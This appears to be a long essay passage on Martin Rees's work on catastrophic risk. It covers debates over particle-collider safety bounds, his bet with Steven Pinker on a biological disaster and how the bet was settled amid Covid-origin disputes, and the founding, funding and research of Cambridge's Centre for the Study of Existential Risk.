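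A chance of one in 50 million is comparable to an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Multiplied by six billion people, it gives an average of 120 deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everybody as at least as bad as the certain death of that average number. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the supernova bound, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

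De Rújula would have been right to object to 120 as a forecast, because it is a ceiling, as Kent himself stressed. Everything in both reviews is consistent with a risk of exactly zero. However, the physicists had at first offered the ceilings as sufficient reassurance on their own. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound, the expected number of disasters over that period is one, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They removed the remark after Kent criticised it and explicitly declined to say what risk was acceptable.

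The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the least favourable assumptions hold and RHIC had one chance in 100,000 of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would be expected to have produced about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. The Moon would then have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving to the present.

Kent based a stricter standard on British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of serious harm to a handful of people below one in a million a year. Scaled up to the world's population, the limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If people could otherwise live on Earth for another billion years at present numbers, a disaster would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit drops to 10⁻²². With those future lives included, a one in 50 million chance of disaster means an expected loss of two billion lives.

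Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse it by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. His argument is the stronger one, but his own strictest limit, 10⁻²², is hard to use because it is doubtful that anyone could show a new experiment to be that safe. He also conceded that benefits might justify a larger risk. His advice on who should decide is more practical. He wanted the acceptable risk to be agreed well before the experiment, by a group that includes experts with no stake in it. Wagner later sued over the LHC, and a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case in 2008 without ruling on whether the machine was safe.

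### Evidence from survivors

Hut and Rees's argument had a gap that went unnoticed for two decades. If the vacuum had decayed in our past light cone, nobody would be here. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that survivors would observe a safe past even if such disasters were common and they had just been lucky. The survival of planets and old stars elsewhere is better evidence about black holes and strangelets, because we could have seen those bodies destroyed and lived. We could not see vacuum decay elsewhere and survive, since its effects arrive as fast as the light that would reveal them.

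Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If decay often sterilised large regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before it struck. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as dangerous as accelerators, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

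Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that a planet's chance of surviving for a given time after it forms does not depend on when it formed. Its birth date is evidence only about disasters that would also have prevented its birth. Black holes and strangelets mostly would not have done so, but vacuum decay would, and that is the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as ten, and denied that a risk of 10⁻¹² was reassuringly small. It amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year among people now alive, but 100,000 a year by his estimate if future lives are counted.

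The correction has little effect on the 1983 conclusion. A limit of one decay per billion years allows at most about ten decays in the roughly ten billion years during which the 10⁴⁷ collisions took place. Using ten instead of one in the calculation for RHIC weakens the bound tenfold, but the bound had a margin of dozens of orders of magnitude.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can show that a disaster is extremely unlikely only if the calculation itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula, in which X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound:

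P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possible flaw, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule out black holes. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and if each has a one in 10,000 chance of error, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument contains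 a mistake. In his critique, Kent mistakenly doubled the weakest of the bounds from the Moon, and he corrected the figure in 2015.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues showed that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it bold to assume this without a further argument. The four conditions for a strangelet disaster suggest such an argument. If each had one chance in 100 of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be one in 100 million, and the expected deaths would fall below 0.01. But the conditions are not fully independent, because one error in the theory of quarks could make several of them true together.

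Physicists gave their most convincing answer by combining arguments so that if one failed, another could still hold. Ord and colleagues describe how Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three such arguments to show that black holes made at the LHC would not threaten the Earth. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays and any harm would already be evident. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

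Dar and colleagues had admitted that their safety margin for strangelets would be about 50,000 times smaller at the LHC, which implies a weaker bound on the chance of disaster, about one in 10,000 a year. By 2008 physicists could also use the results of eight years of searches at RHIC, which had found no strangelets. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that these results strengthened the earlier case for safety and that there was "no basis for any concerns".

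Mangano went further in a talk at Oxford, citing probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure can only be the chance of disaster assuming the physics is right. The evidence against a collider catastrophe is still very strong, and stronger than it was in 1999, partly because critics made physicists look for gaps in it.

### Technologies without a natural record

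Rees accepts that answer. When *On the Future* came out in 2018, some news reports said it warned that accelerators might crush the Earth. In Live Science's *No, Particle Accelerators Will Not Destroy the Planet, But Humans Might*, he said that people had been right to think about these dangers beforehand, but that the dangers were "not serious worries". The book still advises physicists to be "circumspect" about creating conditions that have no precedent even in the cosmos, ScienceAlert reported. Rees told Live Science that more care was necessary where there was "no guidance from nature", such as in altering a virus into a form that natural mutation had never produced.

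New viruses evolve constantly in nature, but this record is much less useful than the one for cosmic rays. Evolution favours viruses that spread, whatever their effect on the host, and researchers can combine changes in a laboratory that would hardly ever occur together by chance. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their limit did not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as extinction by engineered microbes.

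Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths works for any technology. The correction for flawed arguments matters less when the estimated risk is large, because one chance in 1,000 of a mistake barely changes an estimate of 5 per cent. For viruses and AI, a reasonable estimate is hard to get. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that for AI there is no alternative to using imprecise and disputed expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the usual objection to Pascalian wagers, that a minute probability outweighs everything else, does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from minute.

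Kent's proposal to set the acceptable risk in advance is harder to apply to research on viruses. Brookhaven had one machine, one director and a starting date, so there was a clear time to demand a review. Many universities and companies can alter a virus, and each can decide for itself whether the risk to everyone else is acceptable.

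## The bet with Steven Pinker on a biological disaster

Rees made a public bet that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in an event starting by the end of 2020. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist whose books document long declines in violence, poverty and disease, bet against him. Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but nobody could establish whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. They eventually settled the bet in Pinker's favour, although both thought at the time that a laboratory was the more likely source.

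### The terms

Rees first predicted in 2002 that a single incident would kill more than a million people within 20 years. He made the prediction for Long Bets, a project that Stewart Brand and the Wired editor Kevin Kelly had just launched. It required people with grand claims about the future to stake money on them in public, with the winnings going to charity (Baer, Baker and colleagues, *Wanna Bet?*, 2002). The South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds* reported that Rees staked $1,000, then the minimum, on his prediction. He told the paper, "I hope I lose," though he expected to win.

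The prediction became a bet only in 2017, when Pinker took the other side. The Long Now Foundation (2020), which runs Long Bets, gives the stakes as $400. The registered prediction was that one case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within six months, and that it would begin before the end of 2020.

Ostertag (2020), in *Better Long*, copied out the rules for counting casualties a few months before the bet fell due. The bettors would use the highest figure from the World Health Organization, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and "BPHS", presumably a British public health body. The count should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not deaths the pathogen caused only indirectly. Rees's original version required a million deaths, so counting hospital patients made the bet easier for him to win, although the six-month limit made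 it harder by ruling out a disease that spread slowly. The terms did not specify who would decide whether a disaster was natural.

The rules of Long Bets allow only even odds, so a bettor who cares about the money should take Rees's side only if he thinks the event more likely than not. By 2017 that was a demanding standard, since a constant yearly risk that gave a 50 per cent chance over the 18 years from 2002 would give only about 14 per cent over the last four. Rees did think the risk was rising. But the bet is a poor guide to what either man thought the probability was, because the sum was small and went to charity, and Rees wanted to lose. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern calls the whole site dysfunctional as a prediction market.

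### Rees's case

The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, quotes Rees's supporting statement in *Wuhan wager* (2024). Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He was worried about terrorist groups, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who design computer viruses. The statement repeats the argument of his 2003 book, including the claim that nobody can enforce the rules everywhere, and adds a deadline.

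Rees and Pinker later gave more scientific background in a joint New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, but sequencing one person's genome now costs less than $1,000. Researchers can also build genes and simple genomes from scratch. In 2011 two groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus more transmissible. In 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Most of the equipment is dual-use, meaning that it works equally well for medicine and weapons. These examples are worrying, but they all involve trained teams in proper laboratories, so they are better evidence for a coming accident than for millions of dangerous amateurs.

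Rees also argued that a long run of good years can mislead. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. Human height is the opposite case, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, so measuring a few hundred people gives a reliable mean. For disease outbreaks, suppose purely for illustration that, among those that kill at least 1,000 people, the share that kill more than x is

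P(more than x deaths) = √(1,000 ÷ x)

Half of these outbreaks kill fewer than 4,000 people. About one in 32 kills more than a million, and one in 1,000 kills more than a billion. Outbreaks ten times as deadly are only about three times rarer, so the largest outbreaks cause most of the deaths. If the worst possible outbreak kills all eight billion people, the average toll is about 5.7 million, over 1,000 times the median. A historian with records of 30 outbreaks would almost certainly have none of the very largest and would badly underestimate the average.

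Rees compared this to financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains. He accepted that the improvements in Pinker's books were real, but thought they could make people too confident. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail". They disagreed about how likely human beings were to cause such an event, and how soon. A thick tail doesn't resolve that disagreement, because the chance of disaster in any given four years could still be very low. It is a good reason to prepare for a man-made epidemic, but it gives little support for betting at even odds that one will come by a certain date.

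### Pinker's case

Pinker argued first that people judge a disaster probable if they can easily imagine it, and that an engineered plague is easy to imagine. He also thought that "moral market forces distort the odds", because the public sees pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as complacent. As a result, he argued, prophecies of doom are plentiful and mostly false. His examples included nuclear war between the superpowers, the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug.

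This is a reason to discount predictions of doom in general, but it is weak evidence about biology in particular. Some of the examples are also doubtful. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before it could do much damage, and the superpowers may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck.

He next argued from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon. On the Long Bets site he listed the nearest precedents: a religious cult's poisoning of 751 people in Oregon, none of whom died; the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five; and an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant, which killed 66. These numbers are tiny beside a million. But if the distribution is fat-tailed, one would expect to see a short list of small events before a big one. The list may also omit the most important precedent, the influenza pandemic of 1977. Its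 strain was almost identical to one from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Pinker's best argument was that very few people both want to cause such a disaster and are able to. If many people wanted senseless destruction, there would be bombings in every city every day, and only a fraction of the few who do want it have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. If one person in a million wants to kill indiscriminately, that makes about 8,000 people worldwide, and if one in 10,000 of those has the ability, the expected number of capable killers is 0.8. Even they would have to avoid mishaps, betrayal and surveillance, which stop most complicated plots. Rees could answer that technology raises the share of people with the ability. If that share rises a hundredfold, there are 80 capable killers, and one success is enough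 for a disaster if the disease spreads worldwide.

None of this does much to support Pinker's position on bioerror, which requires no malice. Each new laboratory that handles dangerous viruses adds to the number of people who could have an accident.

### Common ground on laboratories

In 2021 Rees and Pinker agreed that natural pandemics are a permanent threat, and probably a growing one because of crowded living and air travel. For that reason, Pinker would not have taken a bet that included them. They also agreed that states and most terrorist groups have a reason not to use contagious weapons, since nobody can predict where a disease will spread, and that the worst case is a lone fanatic, Rees's usual example. Both thought the world had been badly prepared for Covid-19, whatever its origin.

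Their main practical proposal was tighter security and independent monitoring for laboratories that study lethal pathogens. They cited a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. They did not call for a ban on gain-of-function experiments. Supporters of the H5N1 work said it would help scientists prepare vaccines before a similar strain arose naturally, while critics thought the risk of a leak or a theft too great. The American government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the funding ban in 2017.

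Monitoring several hundred known laboratories is much easier than watching every hobbyist, which reduces the apparent conflict between the proposal and the same article's claim that nobody can enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide. Rees and Pinker did not address the hard parts, which are who would do the inspecting and what would happen to a government that refused.

### How they settled the bet

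Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) cites Johns Hopkins University's count of 1.8 million deaths in 2020, before adding people who were hospitalised and survived. But a natural pandemic did not count, so the commentary was premature in declaring that Rees had already won.

Rees and Pinker discussed the result by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts thought that the virus had jumped to humans from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought he could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the pandemic began. They agreed at once to wait, although this was against Pinker's interest and Rees had hoped to lose. By June, when they published their article, the laboratory theory had gained support, and President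 Biden had ordered a report from the intelligence agencies within 90 days. Rees and Pinker warned that the bet might never be settled.

In 2022, according to Ridley, they agreed on a new test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. The test came from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The final forecast, from 588 forecasters, was 1 per cent, and the question resolved to "No". Pinker recalled in *Betting men* (2024), a letter to the Spectator, that they had put off a decision until Metaculus set up the question. Metaculus lists the question as opening in February 2020, almost a year before they deferred the bet, so either Pinker's memory was slightly off or Metaculus revised the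 question later.

Pinker sent the letter in December 2024, weeks before the deadline, and wrote of having won. He was replying to Ridley, who had argued that the wrong man was about to win. Ridley had gone through the 11 agencies and found that most, including the American, European, Canadian and Japanese ones, had expressed no view on the origin. The Chinese agency was never going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Under the rule, an agency's silence counted in Pinker's favour. A speaker in a discussion at the Hoover Institution observed that most reports on the origin had come from intelligence and national security agencies and from Congress, rather than from the American or European CDC. The rule therefore excluded many of the official bodies that had studied the question most closely.

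Another reasonable rule could have given another winner.

| Test | Answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view of experts, January 2021 | Animal origin | Pinker |
| Two of 11 public health agencies favour a laboratory by the end of 2024 (the rule used) | No | Pinker |
| Most US intelligence bodies favour a laboratory by the end of 2024 | No | Pinker |
| Any two US government agencies favour a laboratory by the end of 2024 | Yes: the FBI and the Department of Energy | Rees |
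| The two bettors' own opinions, late 2024 | Laboratory more likely | Rees |

The third answer comes from another question, which Metaculus (2021) resolved at the same time. The last comes from Ridley, who asked Rees and Pinker what they believed. Rees thought the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin". Pinker put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, although he expected to win.

Pinker argued in his defence that a scientist should keep revising an opinion as evidence arrives, but a bet needs a fixed criterion and a date, or the loser can postpone payment for ever. He accepted Ridley's point that his win did not resolve the scientific question. This is a fair defence of paying up, but it does not make the criterion a good one, which measured whether public health officials were willing to speak.

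Rees told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan, because a known villain would worsen relations between America and China. He and Pinker had earlier warned that proof of a leak might also turn people against science and lead to excessive regulation. Those dangers are real, but his hope is odd for someone who wants safer laboratories. If a leak did kill millions of people, knowing how it happened would be the most useful information for preventing another leak.

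### The origin of Covid-19 in 2026

Official bodies still disagree. In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts reported to the WHO (2025) that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species, but the WHO's director-general kept all hypotheses open. China had not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on safety at the city's laboratories. In a 2026 Nature article, reproduced in part in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the panel's members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that nobody could be certain without more data.

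The American government takes the opposite view. The White House website has a page entitled *Lab Leak* (2025), and in June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released nearly 400 pages of records. The accompanying statement, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), described research at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak. The records themselves are less conclusive. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for potential coronavirus release*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a May 2020 report in which analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. Either kind of escape would have won the bet for Rees, but the analysts did not conclude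 that one had happened.

Both sides of the scientific dispute rely on circumstantial evidence. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, although nobody has identified an infected animal there. Ridley relies on a research proposal from the year before the outbreak, to which scientists at the Wuhan institute were party. The plan was to insert a furin cleavage site, which can help a virus enter human cells, into a bat virus of the same family as the pandemic virus. The pandemic virus has such a site, and no other known member of that family does. This is a striking coincidence, but the proposal does not prove that anybody did the experiment. The two sides are also working from different evidence, since the WHO had asked to see governments' intelligence reports and, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*,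 had not received them.

### What a lost bet is worth as evidence

Suppose that Rees's view implied a 50 per cent chance of the event by the deadline and Pinker's implied 5 per cent. The figures are only illustrative. Someone who began with equal trust in both views, and then learned for certain that no such event had happened, should revise that trust by Bayes's theorem:

trust in Rees = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

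A clean loss therefore lowers trust in Rees from 50 to about 34 per cent. This does little to refute him, because someone who says 50 per cent expects to be wrong half the time. Ten clean losses on separate questions would lower trust to about 0.2 per cent. If the event had definitely happened, trust would have risen from 50 to 91 per cent after this one bet, because Pinker considered it so unlikely.

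The actual result was much less informative. Suppose that, even if the virus came from a laboratory, there was a 90 per cent chance that fewer than two of the listed agencies would say so by the deadline. The chance of a "No" was then 95 per cent on Rees's view and 99.5 per cent on Pinker's, so a "No" lowers trust in Rees only from 50 to 49 per cent. Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon, on whether five metals would become more expensive within ten years, avoided this problem because anyone could look up the prices. They had fallen, and Simon won.

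Evidence about the virus's origin matters more than how the bet was settled. Anyone who shares Pinker's 60 per cent estimate of a laboratory leak should put their trust in Rees at about 68 per cent, the weighted average of 91 per cent if the virus leaked and 34 per cent if it did not. On these assumptions, Pinker should have become more confident in Rees's view even though he won the bet. The average falls below 50 per cent only for those who put the chance of a leak below about 28 per cent, as many virologists do.

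A commentator at UnHerd wrote in 2021 that if a bioerror had caused the pandemic, it would be wise to pay more attention to people like Rees than to Pinker. That would be right on this subject, but such an error would not undermine Pinker's data on the decline of violence or poverty. It would also support only part of Rees's reasoning, because the Wuhan institute employed professional virologists in a well-known laboratory, while Rees's statement for the bet had emphasised lone weirdos.

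Rees and Pinker also disagree less in practice than their bet implies. Even at Pinker's illustrative probability of 5 per cent, the expected harm from an event with a million casualties is 50,000 casualties, and the possibility of a far larger event (the fat tail) raises that figure. That is enough to justify paying for the laboratory inspections that both men wanted.

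## Founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

For nearly ten years after his 2003 book, Rees wrote and lectured about catastrophe without an institution devoted to the subject. CSER was founded in 2012. The philosopher Huw Price had the idea, the software engineer Jaan Tallinn gave the first money, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist who became its first executive director, raised much of the rest. Newspapers nonetheless tended to present CSER as Rees's centre.

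### How the founders met

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn later said that he was not always so pessimistic. Price already knew the theory that a machine able to improve itself might soon far surpass humans, but he had never met anyone who took the danger so seriously, let alone someone with a successful career in software.

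According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn's concern began in 2007, when he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation. He spent most of a year reading everything else Yudkowsky had written, then gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. When he met Price, he was already funding AI safety research and looking for more people to persuade.

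Price was about to move to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Russell was one of the two men behind the manifesto that led to Pugwash. Price already knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity and wrote mostly about the dangers of biotechnology, and he thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, where the three met and agreed to found a centre.

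### The founding text

The founders launched a website in June 2012 under the name the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) quotes much of their statement. They wrote that people had suggested dangers from AI progress, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and possible extreme effects of climate change. They admitted that it was hard to assess how serious these dangers were, but thought this difficulty was itself a cause for concern, given the stakes. They wanted a multidisciplinary research centre at Cambridge, and hoped to use a little of the university's talent, and of the reputation it had earned in science, to help give humanity a long-term future.

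Unusually, the centre's founders listed reputation among the resources they meant to use. Price explained why when the University of Cambridge announced the centre that November. He said that these ideas can sound like science fiction, and that if some of the risks are real, it is a further danger that serious researchers avoid them for that reason. This is a sensible argument for investigating the risks, but the university's reputation is not evidence of how large they are.

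The founders put AI first on their list, and the university gave it even more prominence by opening its announcement with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Price compared humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them.

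In his 2013 article he argued more fully that human intelligence, which allows us to dominate other species, is the product of biological accidents and limits, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. If technology can escape those limits, we may lose the advantage on which everything else depends. To people who doubted that machines could match us, he replied that the brain produces intelligence from ordinary matter, so it must be possible in principle. He also challenged them to say at what point in evolution, from fish upwards, biology had done something that no machine could do.

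This is a good argument that such machines are possible. It doesn't show that they were near in 2013 or that they would harm us, and Price did not claim it did. He had seen no strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he also saw no good reason to be confident that humans would come through the change reasonably well. Tallinn compared working on the problem to wearing a seat belt, which is worth doing even when an accident is unlikely.

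The founding text referred to "extinction-level risks to our species", whereas Rees worried mainly about civilisational collapse. Price also limited the centre's subject to risks that are "our fault", which left out asteroids and volcanoes. CSER has since moved closer to Rees's views. Its *About us* gives its aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", and the centre now studies volcanoes too.

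The first eight advisers included three philosophers (Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Tim Crane), the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and a professor of law. Bostrom and Chalmers had written about superintelligence, but nobody on the list built AI systems professionally, which is surprising given the prominence of AI in the text. By early 2014 the centre had 26 scientific advisers, including Stephen Hawking and the economist Partha Dasgupta, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. Elon Musk had joined by September of that year (University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014)), and Hebden reported in 2015 that the board included leaders in AI. Price told her that they had deliberately chosen "extremely well-respected" people to counter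 any impression of flakiness.

### What the newspapers made of it

The centre attracted press attention. In September 2013, The Independent covered it under a headline that asked why Bruce Willis, who saves the Earth from an asteroid in the film *Armageddon*, was not on the team, although the founders had left asteroids out. The article, *Stephen Hawking's on the team*, describes a "doomsday list" of disasters, including computers that turn hostile. Two years later, Scientific American called CSER an "apocalypse think tank".

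The mockery was mostly confined to the headlines. Under its mocking headline, the Independent reported respectfully on a speech Rees had just given to the British Science Festival. He had said that people in rich countries worry too much about small hazards such as plane crashes, and that politicians should worry more about disasters that have not happened yet but could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. Not all the drama came from journalists. Spiegelhalter told the paper that if something disrupted the food supply, food would run out and riots would begin in about 48 hours, a very precise forecast for something modern Britain has never experienced.

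The newspaper's main error was to make the centre sound more substantial than it was. It reported that Rees was "leading the initiative" and that scholars had "established" a centre, though further down it described the centre as only a loose coalition so far. At the time CSER had no premises of its own, no long-term funding and no research staff.

### Money and staff

Tallinn's first contribution of nearly $200,000 was enough for lectures, workshops and grant applications but not for a research programme. After the announcement in November 2012, Price asked Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to help raise more. A 2013 post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, describes the two groups' application to the European Research Council that January for a five-year project, "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta.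 The bid got through two rounds but failed in the last, as CSER reported when it announced two new private donors who would help cover the following year.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that the university did not give the centre money, although people imagined that having famous founders would be enough to secure it. Cambridge's humanities research centre housed CSER and gave it some administrative support. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER part-time while also working for Bostrom's institute, and Tallinn's donation paid for the time he spent on CSER.

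The large grants came in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists four. The table adds Tallinn's first donation and two later awards.

| Purpose | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up CSER (Tallinn) | From 2012 | Nearly $200,000 |
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | 2015–2018 | £1.8 million |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | From about 2015 | £0.8 million |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | From about 2015 | £0.3 million |
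| AI policy research, shared with Oxford | From about 2015 | £1 million |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate centre | Ten years from 2016 | £10 million |
| CSER, including a director's salary (Future of Life Institute) | Published in 2023 | $1 million |

The largest of CSER's own grants came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* names Price as the recipient and gives the purpose as finding general ways to assess and manage extreme risks from technology.

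The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that the research staff had grown from one to eight within a year, and Popular Science counted 20-odd researchers in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that he was short of administrators because most of the grants did not allow him to hire any, and warned that all the centre's funding would end in September 2018. A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust and matching gifts from donors kept the centre open. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, in *Fundraising Success*, described this funding as the end of the centre's time as a "start-up".

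### What the centre did

One of CSER's first events, in March 2015, was a debate on the H5N1 bird flu experiments that Rees and Pinker later cited. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, because an escaped virus, though unlikely, could kill more than a billion people. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his figure were 1,000 times too high, which would still mean two deaths per laboratory per year.

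Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had worked on the original study, answered that scientists needed to know which mutations were dangerous in order to decide whether to stockpile antiviral drugs or cull poultry. On Lipsitch's figures, a year's work in one laboratory would have to save more than 2,000 lives on average to justify the risk. That is conceivable. If a natural flu pandemic that would kill 20 million people were certain to come, preventing one in 10,000 of those deaths would save 2,000 lives. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much the findings would help, which may be even harder to estimate than the chance of a leak.

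CSER worked on AI from the start. In January 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting work on safe and beneficial AI, which thousands of researchers signed. Price told Hebden that the subject had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". He was right to say "partly", since in 2014 Bostrom had published his bestseller *Superintelligence* and both Hawking and Musk had given public warnings about AI.

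The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began as a side project of CSER and opened in October 2016, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It studies AI in general, including its ethics and its effects on society. CSER's three grants came to £2.9 million, or about £1 million a year if they all ran for three years. The Leverhulme centre received about the same amount each year, but for ten years, so its funding was far more secure than CSER's.

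CSER's best-known work on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018. Its 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER, came from universities, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI. The report examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use existing or imminent AI over the next five years or so. It warned that attacks that once took skilled labour, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email to each victim, would become cheap. Other attacks would be new, and many would be harder to trace. The report covered hacking, physical attacks with drones and similar devices, and political manipulation through faked video. It advised AI researchers to think about misuse before publishing and, in some cases, to publish less.

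The report mainly warned of the danger Rees had raised in 2003, that technology lets fewer people do more harm, although he did not help to write it. Its argument did not depend on superintelligence. Its forecasts about fraud and faked video have held up well. A year after it appeared, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The report had recommended this kind of caution, but OpenAI staff had helped to write it, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

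Other projects had little to do with AI. The centre published 24 papers and other works in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). In "Climate Endgame", Luke Kemp of CSER and his co-authors urged scientists to study the worst that climate change could do, including the collapse of societies. In another paper, researchers warned that the world was unprepared for a huge volcanic eruption, which they thought had about a one in six chance of happening this century. CSER also supported a parliamentary group and gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry that Rees had proposed.

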